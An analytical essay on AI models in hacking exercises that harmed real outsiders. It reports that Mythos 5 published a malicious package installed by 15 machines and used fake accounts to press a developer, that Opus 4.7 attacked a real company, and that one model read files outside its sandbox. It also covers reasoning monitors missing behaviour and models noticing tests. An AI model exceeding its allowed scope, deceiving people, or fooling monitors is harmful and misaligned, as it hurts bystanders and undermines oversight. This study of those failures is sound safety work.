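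The setup resembled a field exercise, with an invented opponent, an objective to capture, and a boundary that the organisers believed was closed. The instructions did not list which systems the models could attack, so the models had no equivalent of rules of engagement. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the model could reach it and its name matched the fictional company's. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when researchers replayed the situation.

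The most worrying case was Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside machines installed it. Throughout the incident, the model mostly treated the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. Only about 1 per cent of the model's actions during the incident were followed by reasoning that clearly interpreted the evidence that way.

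Anthropic then replayed the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs of a real internet made it more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11 per cent of replays to about 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the exercise's limits made it stop 90 per cent of the time immediately afterwards, but only 40 per cent after three more turns of its own work.

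That last result may matter most in practice for an armed force. An order given at the start of a long mission may not have the same effect hours later, even if the agent would obey it immediately on receiving it.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) the model took actions beyond the exercise's scope that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

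### Did the models game the exercise?

Specification gaming requires behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose. The models clearly defeated the purpose when they attacked outsiders, because the exercises were meant to measure hacking skill without hurting anyone.

The first half is doubtful. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another package, so its attack on the repository had not delivered the flag. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company, which looks more like a mistake about the target than a way to score. An agent that does harm and still fails its task is not much like the boat that earned a record score by going in circles.

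The case would be stronger if one of these attacks had produced the flag. Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the specification, and the open internet connection was a flaw in the environment that the designers had assumed did not exist. A flag won through it would be a high score that depended on that assumption being false. But the planned route may have been partly legitimate. Anthropic thinks players may have been meant to plant a package for the fictional target to install, though not in the real repository.

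There is also no good evidence that the models learned this behaviour by gaming rewards during training. Anthropic found examples of the same biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it identified no single cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already traced the configuration incidents to an insecure test environment as well as to the models' conduct. The September assessment calls the conduct recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which is a better description than gaming. The incidents are still relevant to the theory, because an agent that pursues a stated objective so single-mindedly would probably exploit a flaw in its reward if it found one.

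### Rate, harm and detection

Gaming can become rarer while each case does more damage or becomes harder to catch. Anthropic ran models through a simulated copy of an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were clearly better, but 30 per cent would be intolerable for an action that could do serious harm outside the exercise. The same rate of hacking on a timing test would be a nuisance, because the worst result is a misleading score.

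Whether an agent got past a restriction doesn't determine how severe an incident is, either. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The repository attack also began with access the model was not meant to have, but it reached other people's machines.

Unnoticed gaming can increase even when an agent games fewer tasks, if the monitor catches a smaller share of cases. Suppose an old agent games 10 per cent of its tasks and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those cases, so 0.5 per cent of all tasks contain unnoticed gaming. If a new agent games only 2 per cent of its tasks but the monitor catches just half of those cases, the unnoticed share doubles to 1 per cent.

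Pan and colleagues found it difficult to detect their misbehaving agents, even in simple cases. They compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but no version of the comparison worked in every task. One version ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45 per cent of the time in the pandemic task, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

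Monitors that read a language model's reasoning can also be misled by what the model presents, like the evaluator watching the robot hand from the wrong angle. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents, they caught all but the one involving Mythos 5. They would have missed that one because the model repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated, and the monitor also treated it as simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

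### When a model suspects a test

A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it, and newer models are more likely to notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from Anthropic's audits, in which one system inspects a model's internal activity and another judges whether a belief about being tested influenced a real choice. This happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting how common the suspicion is but giving little indication of how it changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

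The possible effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. If the measured rate is r, its rate when it suspects nothing is

r ÷ (1 − s).

Mythos 5.2 recorded a rate of 3.1 per cent in the weakened sandbox. If it suspected a test in 43 per cent of those scenarios, its rate in the scenarios where it suspected nothing would be 5.4 per cent. If it suspected a test in 90 per cent, that rate would be 31 per cent. To explain the whole drop from Mythos 5's 39 per cent, suspicion would have to reach 92 per cent, assuming that Mythos 5 suspected nothing. The audit figure comes from different scenarios, so it cannot be put directly into the formula.

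Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks a target is simulated may see no harm in attacking it. In Anthropic's copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation, which was true. Their 30 per cent rate could therefore overstate how often they would harm a real target. It could also be accurate, since Mythos 5 had said it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

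XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better in tests like these because training improved them or because they had become better at recognising an evaluation. One way to find out, suggested by the replays of the repository attack, is to make the same scenario look more or less real and compare what the model does. Mythos 5 acted much the same either way until the evidence was beyond doubt. If Mythos 5.2 kept its low rate in scenarios it took to be real, suspicion alone could not explain the improvement.
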